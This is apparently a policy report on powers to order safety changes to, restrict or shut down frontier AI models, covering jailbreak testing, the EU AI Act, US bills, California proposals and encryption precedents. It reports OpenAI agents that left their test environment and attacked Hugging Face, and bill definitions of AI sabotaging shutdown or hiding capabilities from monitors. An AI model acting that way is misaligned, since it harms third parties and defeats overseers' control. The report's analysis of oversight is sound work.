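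A required result is hard to define because nobody can count all successful misuse. The order therefore has to specify a test, including the harmful tasks, the number of attempts and the skill of the testers. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts succeed, testers need about 300 attempts without a success. For 0.1 per cent, they need about 3,000. Even then, the finding applies only to attempts like the ones they made, and real attackers may try something else.

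The order should also limit wrongful blocks, or the developer could comply by refusing nearly everything. It should set a fixed definition of misuse as well. Anthropic says its newest cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.1 produce 60 per cent fewer false positives than before, partly because the company now lets the model look for software flaws, though not write code to exploit them. Some of that improvement therefore comes from a change in what the company allows.

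Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks that could help with these definitions. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort it takes and how easily others could find it. An authority could require quick fixes for jailbreaks that score high and give developers more time for the rest. A scale like this might have narrowed the dispute over Fable 5 in June, but officials should test it independently because the companies drafting it would be subject to the orders.

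For the security of model weights, an order works better if it names the measures a company must take rather than the result it must achieve. Theft is rare, so a year without one is weak evidence of how well a company is protected, whereas an inspector can check for encryption and access limits. Naming the measure also suits an emergency, when there may be no time to agree on a test and the safest order is to switch the model off.

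### Testing after a change

A developer that retrains a model to satisfy one order could accidentally remove a safeguard it had added for another. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a form of further training that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material. It worked well at first, but quickly became ineffective when they then trained the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text.

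The researchers also tried to strengthen their filtered models by training them on false information about dangerous biology, but this often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

The developer needs to test more than the fault that led to the order. It should also check whether the model now refuses more harmless requests and whether the older safeguards still work. It should run these tests on the version it plans to release, with the same tools and compression that customers will get.

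Whether the change needs a new notice should depend on how much it alters the model. If the developer only adjusts a classifier, a short report with test results from before and after the change should usually be enough. Further training can affect any part of the model's behaviour, so the developer should repeat its main safety tests and send the authority the results before release. If the developer trains a new model on different data, it should give notice as it would for any other new model.

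Because compute thresholds can miss further training, the order should specify which later changes the developer must report. But requiring officials to approve every adjustment would delay improvements like the August biology update.

### Models with published weights

An order to the developer cannot change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, because the developer doesn't control the computers they run on. An authority could ask download sites to remove the model, or ask cloud companies that run it to add classifiers. Either step would make the original model harder to get or misuse, but people could still run their private copies unchanged.

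The developer therefore has to make the important changes before publication. Data filtering has some of the best evidence behind it, though O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps of further training is not a lot in absolute terms. They think a lack of good training material may be a bigger obstacle to restoring the knowledge than limited computing power. Before release, testers should retrain and compress copies of the model to see whether its safeguards survive, since others will be free to do the same.

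Another approach is to gather the hazardous knowledge in one part of the model and remove that part before publication. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to produce two versions of a model from a single training run, so that a developer could publish the safer one and keep the complete one for trusted users. The experiments used small models, of 64 million and 254 million parameters, and harmless subjects such as Spanish. The method also has to be part of the original training. Some models are divided into sections called experts and use only some of them for each piece of text. For these models, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* proposes moving the hazardous knowledge into experts that can be removed.

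A developer can also offer the model through its own servers for a few months and publish the weights only if no serious problem appears. Researchers and companies that need their own copy would have to wait, but officials could learn from real use while the developer could still change the model or switch it off.

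## Powers to order changes, restrict a model or withdraw it

The European Commission has the broadest power in force over frontier models. Since 2 August 2026, the date given on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93* page, it has been able to ask a provider to reduce a model's risks, restrict access to it or take it off the European market. No American official has a comparable power written for AI. Members of Congress have proposed several such powers, and in June the Commerce Department used export controls to get a similar result.

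### The European Commission's powers

Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* page lists the AI Act's enforcement articles in order, from monitoring and expert alerts to requests for information, evaluations and finally measures. The Commission does not always have to take every step.

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documents that the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to assess whether it is complying. The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page does not require the Commission to suspect a breach. The Commission can also act on a substantiated request from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, if the panel needs the information for its work and the request is proportionate. Each request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline. Requests are binding because the provider "shall supply" the information.

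Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can do this if the information obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can ask for access to the model and its source code, so officials do not have to rely on the developer's own test results.

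The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission requests information or measures. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can issue a formal decision that makes the commitment binding and declares that there are no further grounds for action. Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department in June worked similarly, except that the European commitments must address a systemic risk.

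The Commission's strongest powers are in Article 93, and it can use them "where necessary and appropriate", according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. It can ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation. If an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level", it can ask for measures to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also affects customers who already have the model.

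Oddly, the law requires an evaluation only before the Commission asks for measures to reduce risk. Read literally, it would let the Commission ask for a recall, which is far more drastic, without evaluating the model. A provider would reply that a recall cannot be appropriate on weaker evidence than a new safeguard requires, and a court might well agree, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate. But the literal reading would be useful in an emergency, when an evaluation could take weeks.

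A request under Article 93 is in substance a modification order, because Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that fails to comply with one. A recital of the Act reproduced by Springlex (2024) also describes such requests as a way of enforcing providers' obligations, although Article 93 uses "binding" only for commitments. The Commission still depends on the provider to carry out the request, and restricting a model's availability on the market does not affect a model that a developer uses only in-house.

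By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had used Article 93 against any provider. This is weak evidence of inactivity, because its new powers were only four months old and officials can request information or hold a dialogue in private. But the Commission may not hear about problems soon enough to act. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a site that distributes code to programmers. The company has also not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the legal scope of the reporting duty is unclear. Both incidents happened before the Commission's new powers began, but the scope of the duty is still unclear.

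### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the House of Representatives on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to maintain the ability to stop or restrict their own models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it but, as Anadolu Agency points out, the government would not have a switch of its own.

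The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at the prevailing price of cloud computing. If an Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed costs $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 9 x 10^25 FLOP, close to California's threshold of 10^26. If the price halved, the bill's threshold would double to about 1.8 x 10^26 FLOP. The threshold therefore rises as computing gets cheaper, which keeps smaller developers outside the bill's scope but could also exclude models that remain dangerous.

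A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase refers to one particular model, a large company's newest model would be exempt at first because it earned nothing the year before. The sponsors probably did not intend this, and the department could fix it in the rules it must issue within 90 days of enactment and update every year.

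The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
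- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The last category has no minimum level of harm. An incident might qualify if an AI agent asked to tidy a customer's files also reorganised the customer's calendar. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

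An emergency order from the Secretary could require a company to stop the system from answering requests, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. A separate part of the bill lists milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The Secretary must consider requiring companies to be ready to take these steps when there is a credible risk of an incident. Because an emergency order "may include" the stronger measures, it could probably require the milder ones too. The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after an incident had occurred, so the bill would not let officials hold back a model because a test had shown it to be dangerous.

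An order would require the company to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It would have no expiry date.

Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count, and Anadolu Agency suggests that the Hugging Face attack, which prompted the bill, might therefore not have triggered it. The opposite reading is also possible, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had left theirs when they attacked another company's live systems. If the sponsors want to cover such cases, they could specify that the exception ends when a model leaves the test environment.

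### The FRONTIER Act and other federal bills

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would allow the Secretary of Commerce to act before anyone is hurt. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, with four co-sponsors from both parties. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader framework, the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026). The discussion draft of that framework, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), would already have let the government license private organisations to assess AI developers.

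Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these assessors, called independent verification organisations. Every "very large" developer would have to hire one. A developer is very large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The assessor would have continuing access to unredacted records and would judge whether the developer's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". In the bill, this means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks.

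This standard could be quite lenient. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 10 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the benefits outweigh it, but few people would call that risk acceptable. The definition does not set a maximum level of risk, though assessors could take a stricter view of the probabilities and the Under Secretary could require better methods as a condition of a licence.

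If an assessor concludes that a model's precautions are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill sets the same minimum harm for a catastrophic risk as California's SB 53, and the harm must come from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

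The Secretary would not have to wait for a referral to suspend or restrict a model. The power covers every developer above 10^26 FLOP, including those too small to need an assessor, and applies to development and internal use as well as release. An order can apply only to some users or purposes, or can depend on whether certain safeguards are in place. For example, the Secretary could suspend public access to a model until a classifier blocked a particular technique, while hospitals continued to use it. If the developer could remove the risk, the order must describe how, so a restriction could work as a modification order.

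The Secretary can first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem, though an immediate danger can justify skipping this step. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding that includes its factual basis, and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding. If the Secretary issued a provisional order on day 0 and a final order on day 45, the model could be unavailable until day 135 without a renewal. The time limits therefore would not guarantee a shorter interruption than the export controls on Anthropic, which lasted 18 days. But the Secretary would have to justify the restriction again to extend it, and the bill also requires the Secretary to lift it once the stated conditions have been met.

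The order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. A developer could not avoid the order by compressing the model or distilling it into a smaller one.

Under the bill, Commerce officials would have had to make a different case against Fable 5 in June. They would have needed to find a risk of mass casualties or very large property damage, and describe how Anthropic could fix it. Anthropic's point that other models could produce the same answers might not have been a good defence, because the bill excludes risks from publicly available information only if it is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic could still have argued that the model's help was "publicly available" under another part of the definition.

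Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under the act, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms. They could not use an older law to avoid the act's procedure. But this limit applies only if catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for the restriction. The June letter reportedly relied on the risk of access by foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could try the same ground.

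A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give the Department of Energy 90 days from enactment to start standardised, sometimes classified, evaluations of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The evaluations would examine dangers such as loss of control, use by foreign adversaries and threats to critical infrastructure, so officials could gather evidence without waiting for an incident.

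None of these bills had become law by late November. House leaders sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed by 3 January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers in January and could push AI legislation through, but they may face resistance from the White House, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

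### California's recommendations and Amodei's proposal

On 18 November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations that go well beyond the state's existing publication and reporting requirements. He had asked for them in a September executive order, and his advisers included Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, academics who work on AI governance. According to Random Lengths News, the recommendations call for the state itself to set baseline safety standards, with independent testing during training, development and deployment.

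The recommendations would require companies to have verified plans for shutting down their models, and would let California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. The announcement does not define an emergency or specify how long a shutdown could last. Because these are only recommendations, the state has no new power to stop a model for now. Governor Newsom has already signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors.

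The FRONTIER Act could prevent California from adopting much of this, because it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning independent verification, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The barred subjects do not include emergency shutdown, so California is more likely to remain able to adopt that recommendation.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already called for the federal government to have the power to block models. On 10 June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework under which developers would test their models for catastrophic risks and answer to an agency that could act on the results. It would cover models above 10^25 FLOP from companies with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Quartz (2026).

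Amodei's essay of 30 November, the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out five principles for legislation. Developers would assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run mandatory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to employees'. The government could block the training or deployment of a model whose capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

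The remaining principle is that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop later ones. The 30-day period in Executive Order 14409 instead comes before partners get access. Under Amodei's rule, customers might be able to use a model before the developer's researchers could use it to build its successor. If a 60-day wait had started on 24 February, when Claude Mythos Preview went into internal use, Anthropic could not have used the model for such research until 25 April, 18 days after announcing it.

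Anthropic plans to test a much shorter wait of 14 days. It has also postponed training its next advanced model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That also helps explain why he wants a law, since a company that waits 90 days on its own could lose much of its lead, while a rule for everyone would set each company back less relative to its American competitors.

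Amodei rejects a complete pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar thinks this position does not go far enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

The table compares the five main powers as of December 2026. Only the European one is law.

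| Measure and status | Who decides | Evidence required | Stage | Change or shutdown | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | European Commission | For risk reduction, serious concern after an evaluation; for restriction, withdrawal or recall, "necessary and appropriate" | Mainly after release | Either | No fixed limit |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has already occurred | Mainly after release | Either | No fixed limit |
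| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough at first | From training onwards | Suspension or restriction, which can depend on safeguards | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable |
| California (recommendations) | The state | An emergency, not yet defined | Testing at every stage; shutdown in an emergency | Shutdown, plus a cap on self-improvement | Not yet set |
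| Amodei (proposal) | US government | Capabilities above set limits without matching safeguards | Training and deployment | Blocking until safeguards improve | 60 to 90 days before use in AI research; blocking described as temporary |

### Should governments have this power?

Lieu's case for the Kill Switch Act rests mainly on the incidents of summer 2026. In an interview published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), he said that Congress needed to pass the bill that year because advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation. The incidents are good evidence that models can do damage nobody asked for, but weaker evidence that a shutdown order would prevent it. The attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible, and the company then moved to contain them without an order. Under the bill, it would have had another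 15 days to report a covered incident. An order would matter more if a developer knew about a problem but kept a profitable model running.

The June order against Anthropic provides a better argument for legislation. It showed that the government could and would stop a frontier model, but Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) pointed out that it was still unclear who should decide, what evidence should be enough and how the public would know that the decision was justified. Obernolte makes a related argument in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, saying that his bill would give developers clear rules as well as protect the public.

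Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that officials could use a kill switch quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and thinks they are much more likely to misuse it. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls such a power over a communications technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if abused, and raises free speech concerns. According to the article, supporters of a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch abandoned it partly because of similar fears.

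His point about speed is convincing for attacks that last hours or days, but less so for a flaw that attackers can exploit for weeks. The danger of misuse is also real, but rejecting these bills would not remove it, because officials can still use export controls. The FRONTIER Act protects against misuse considerably better than the Kill Switch Act. It requires a written finding and an expiry date for any final order, and publication of the order with limited redactions. But a Secretary who wanted to punish a critic could still issue a provisional order and explain it fully later.

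Thierer also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do what the law requires and then stop competing to be safer. This seems a bigger problem for licensed assessments than for a shutdown power, because a company might present a favourable assessment as proof that its model is safe. The FRONTIER Act would largely protect assessors from lawsuits over disasters involving models they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. They could lose their licences for missing a serious weakness, but only if someone discovered it. Amodei's proposal would partly address Thierer's concern by keeping companies liable for harm even if they had followed the new rules, which would give them a reason to do more than the minimum.

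Thierer also objects that American restrictions do not bind Chinese developers, who could gain from delays in the United States. Amodei would address this by tightening controls on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that American companies have more time to be careful. How much time they gain depends on how well the controls work. Thierer's objection is stronger against a routine waiting period, which slows every advanced model, than against an emergency order that officials rarely use.

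Some critics suspect Amodei of wanting strict rules to protect Anthropic's position, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that his June essay would revive that charge. Anthropic's proposed revenue and spending thresholds would spare small start-ups, but a competitor just above them would have to pay for similar tests from a much smaller budget than Anthropic's. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals also met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

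Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when they would be justified. The two House bills do name decision-makers, but different ones. If Congress passed both as written, the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause could prevent Homeland Security from acting on an imminent catastrophic risk, because the Kill Switch Act does not mention the Commerce Department's procedure.

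The reach of a shutdown is also unclear. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that build a covered model into their own systems, if they meet the revenue test. An order to the developer could therefore interrupt a bank's software or a hospital's records system as well as a chatbot. The bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing rules on shutdown capability, but the section on emergency orders has no such requirement.

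The criticism about timing applies most strongly to the Kill Switch Act, which defines loss of control very broadly, and to California's provision, which does not define "emergency". The FRONTIER Act has a narrower trigger, but officials would still have to decide what makes a risk "impending". Congress could reduce the uncertainty by requiring the Commerce Department to publish its test methods before issuing a final order. The bill now requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary has already published relevant methods, which gives a Secretary who wants more freedom a reason not to publish any.

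## Earlier notice duties and modification orders for software makers

Long before frontier AI, governments required software companies to report products in advance and sometimes ordered them to change those products. American companies must submit some encryption products to the government and wait 30 days before exporting them to much of the world. Britain can order a communications company to remove encryption from its own service. Legislators attached conditions to most of these powers, many of which would also suit AI models. But most of the earlier orders helped investigators read people's data, while the orders proposed for AI are meant to make a product safer.

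### Encryption exports

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the US government controlled most encryption software as a munition. The Commerce Department then took over, and in January 2000 it allowed most exports under a licence exception called ENC. BIS's *Part 740* defines a licence exception as permission to export, under stated conditions, an item that would otherwise need a licence.

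For the more sensitive products, one condition is that the exporter send the government a classification request describing the product's encryption. According to BIS, a coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, reviews these requests. Fort Meade is also the headquarters of the National Security Agency, which decides which models Executive Order 14409 covers.

Some products, such as encryption chips and programmers' toolkits, have a waiting period. BIS's *License Exception ENC* lets exporters ship them to a list of mostly allied countries, including Germany, as soon as they file a request for review, but makes them wait 30 days before shipping to other countries, such as Brazil. After 30 days they can ship even if BIS has not finished its review, except to embargoed countries such as Iran. The 30 days do not include time BIS spends waiting for information it has requested.

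Officials have narrowed the review over time. In October 2000 they removed the wait for exports to the European Union and several other allies, in a rule in the Federal Register (2000). In 2010 they replaced the 30-day review of most mass-market products with a registration and an annual report, according to a copy of the rule on the legal database vLex. Today exporters can classify most products themselves, and BIS requires only the annual report. For some items, including network infrastructure and unpublished source code, BIS still requires a classification request and twice-yearly sales reports.

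Published source code has a much lighter rule. Under BIS guidance archived in 2009, a programmer who put encryption code online had to email the government its web address, or a copy, by the time of export, but did not have to wait for an answer. Since 2021 BIS has required this email only for "non-standard cryptography", which broadly means methods neither published nor approved by a recognised standards body. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* gives the same account, but a BIS guidance page still implies that all published encryption code needs the email. The regulation takes priority over the guidance, though a cautious programmer might send an unnecessary email.

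Developers of open-weight AI models could send a similar email with almost no effort, and officials would then know where to find each model. But the email would arrive when the weights were already public. To leave time for changes, developers would have to give notice some weeks before publication.

The encryption rules are a good precedent for a short wait that ends automatically, and for dropping the wait once officials know which products matter. Commercial pressure and court rulings that treated code as speech also contributed to the decision to relax the rules, so it does not prove that regulators narrow their own powers unprompted. The rules also apply only to exports. A company could sell its encryption product to Americans without waiting, but a pre-release review of an AI model would delay access for American customers too.

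### Britain's notification notice

In Britain, the Home Secretary can give a telecommunications or postal operator a written notification notice listing the kinds of change to an existing service that it must report in advance. This power comes from a section of the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* that took effect on 20 June 2025, and it applies only to operators that have already helped with a warrant or a similar official demand. The government's *Policy statement on draft regulations for the notification of proposed changes* (2024) says the notices are meant to give officials time to understand how a change could affect their lawful access to data.

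Before issuing a notice, the Home Secretary must consider it necessary and proportionate, consult the operator, and take account of the likely benefits, cost and number of users. A judge does not have to approve the notice. The operator must report a change "a reasonable time before" making it, but how long that is remains open to argument. The operator must also keep the notice secret, and the Home Secretary can ask a court for an injunction if the operator does not comply.

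Under *The Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board) Regulations 2025*, an operator may have to report a change that would materially affect its ability to help the authorities, such as keeping data for a shorter time or closing a service. The regulations exempt operators that serve 10,000 people or fewer, and repairs to defective software that don't change its intended function.

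A rule for AI models could use the same approach, requiring notice of any update that materially weakens a safeguard or adds a dangerous capability and exempting routine repairs. This rule would cover improvements that a compute threshold misses. However, the developer would have to judge which effects are material, so officials would need to give examples.

The notification notice gives the Home Secretary time to issue a technical capability notice, but does not itself let her forbid a change. An operator that receives a technical capability notice can ask for a review. It need not comply during the review, but another part of the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* bars it from making changes that would reduce its ability to help. The review can last 180 days, or longer if the operator, the Home Secretary and a senior judge all agree.

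Suppose an operator reports a planned encryption upgrade on day 0, receives a technical capability notice on day 30 and asks for a review on day 40. It may be unable to launch the upgrade until about day 220, even if the Home Secretary then withdraws the notice. Together, the two powers can delay a product much as a clearance rule does, although neither requires the operator to get permission for an upgrade.

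### Apple and the All Writs Act

In 2016 the US government tried to make Apple write software that would weaken the security of an iPhone. It relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". A court can use the Act to support a power it already has, such as the power to authorise a search.

The leading case is *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), in which the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers dialled from two lines. Courts have drawn three factors from the decision:

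- How closely the company is connected with the matter under investigation.
- Whether the order would place an unreasonable burden on it.
- Whether the government needs its help.

All three factors weighed against the telephone company. Suspected gamblers were using its lines, it already used the same recording devices for its own purposes, and the FBI had no other practical way to carry out the surveillance. The FBI would also pay the company for its help.

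The San Bernardino case concerned an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in the California city in December 2015. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it imposed growing delays between guesses. On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to provide software that would turn off both features and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. At 80 milliseconds per guess, a computer could then try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 13 minutes.

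Judge Pym's order included several limits. The software had to be restricted to that phone, and Apple could keep it on its own premises. Apple could also propose another method. It was to tell the government the reasonable cost of its help, and had five business days to object that the order was unreasonably burdensome.

On the first factor, the government argued that Apple was closely connected because it controlled the phone's software and the phone accepted only updates signed by Apple. Apple replied that it had only made a product that a criminal later used. Apple estimated the burden of building the tool at two to four weeks of work for six to ten employees, but it worried more that other investigators would demand the same tool and that the tool might escape. The government considered Apple's help necessary until 28 March, when it announced that an outside party had helped it get into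 the phone. It dropped the case, so no court ruled on how the factors applied after hearing both sides.

In a similar case in New York, Judge James Orenstein refused on 29 February 2016 to order Apple to help investigators bypass the passcode on a drug suspect's iPhone. He refused even though the phone ran an older operating system, so Apple could extract the data without writing new software, as it had done for other phones. His main reason was that Congress had debated what help companies must give investigators and had not imposed this duty, so a court should not create it under a general law.

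Orenstein added that he would have refused the order even if the Act had applied. Apple had not taken part in the crime, and selling a phone with licensed software did not connect the company to it closely enough. The burden on Apple included its engineers' time and the damage to a business that sells security to its customers. Orenstein also thought the government had not shown that it needed Apple's help, since it had claimed in another case to have a tool that could bypass this kind of passcode and had not shown that the tool would fail here. The government appealed, but withdrew in April after someone gave it the passcode.

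In both cases, investigators got into the phone without the help they had said they needed. An authority should have to show which alternatives it has tried before it orders a company to change its software.

A developer of a closed AI model would have a weaker defence on two of the factors, because the danger would come from its own product, running on its own servers, and nobody else could change the model. Even the burden might look modest if the fix were a classifier like the one for Fable 5. But the Act would probably not help officials get such an order. In the Apple cases, investigators had search warrants for the court to support. An order to make a model safer would have nothing similar to support unless Congress first created a safety duty that courts could enforce.

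### Apple's Advanced Data Protection in Britain

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a technical capability notice requires a company to be able to help with surveillance, but officials still need a warrant or other authority to read messages. A notice can require the company to remove encryption that it has applied to its users' data. It can also cover companies and actions outside the United Kingdom.

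The conditions are stricter than for a notification notice. The Home Secretary must consult the operator and consider the technical feasibility and cost of compliance as well as the benefits. A Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must then approve the decision. According to GUARDINT's copy of the Act, a Commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, and the Home Secretary can usually ask the head of the Commissioners to decide instead.

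An operator that disagrees with a notice can request a review, which also involves a Technical Advisory Board with members from industry and the security services (Computer Weekly, *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’*). The notice must allow a reasonable time for each step and lapses after two years unless the government renews it. The government must contribute to the operator's costs.

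The dispute with Apple concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for its iCloud storage service. Apple normally keeps keys to customers' backups and photos, so it can recover them for a customer or hand them to the police. With the setting on, only the customer has the keys, so Apple cannot supply readable data even with a warrant. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had ordered Apple to provide access to data protected by the setting.

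Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain later that month. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order as Britons Lose Access* reports that Apple still offered it everywhere else, and that its messaging and video-call services remained end-to-end encrypted in Britain. Apple said it had never built a backdoor into its products and never would. The order led the company to withdraw a security feature from a whole country, including from people who were not suspected of any crime.

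Apple took the government to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Secretary wanted even the existence of the case kept secret. In April, Singh and Johnson (2025) refused this in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, so the public learned who the parties were and what kind of notice they were disputing.

The order changed before the tribunal ruled on whether it was lawful. The first version reportedly applied to users outside Britain, and the US government objected. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, which according to IBTimes UK covers only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple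 brought a second in July 2026, as Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) recount in their judgment of 19 November.

The three judges decided that the parties may publicly confirm that Apple has received a notice. According to *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), they held that the Home Secretary had not shown that confirmation would harm national security. They inferred that the government had authorised officials to brief the press, and anyone with "even a passing interest" already knew about the notice.

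The ruling did not cancel the notice or decide whether it was lawful. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reported that in late November British users still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection. The parties expect the case to be heard in full in the first half of 2027, together with a challenge by Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals. By then British customers will have been without the feature for about two years.

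The British law contains most of the safeguards one might want, but the reasons for the notice are secret, so it is hard to tell how well those safeguards worked. The main known change in the notice's scope followed pressure from the US government, and few AI developers could count on a foreign government to negotiate for them.

### Limits on design in Australia and the United States

Under Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018, agencies can ask a company for voluntary help, order it to help in ways it already can, or use a technical capability notice to make it build something new. To issue such a notice, the Attorney-General needs the communications minister's approval and must be satisfied that the notice is reasonable, proportionate, practicable and technically feasible. The company normally gets 28 days of consultation and can ask a technical expert and a former judge to assess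 the proposal. It should neither profit nor lose money from complying.

The law bans any order that would make a company build a "systemic weakness" into encryption or another form of electronic protection, or stop the company from repairing one. A systemic weakness is one that affects a whole class of technology. The law allows a weakness introduced only into devices or services connected with a particular person, unless it is likely to endanger other people's information.

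This line is hard to apply to the San Bernardino software. The FBI wanted it for one phone, which sounds targeted, but Apple argued that criminals could adapt it for others. An Australian court would have to decide how likely that was. A demand for access to everyone's Advanced Data Protection backups would be easier to judge. It would probably be unlawful because it would weaken the encryption of every user who chose the setting.

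A ban on systemic changes would make no sense for AI safety, since a new classifier is useful only if it applies to nearly all users. But the part about repairs would be valuable, because an authority that freezes a model during an investigation should not prevent the developer from fixing a newly discovered jailbreak.

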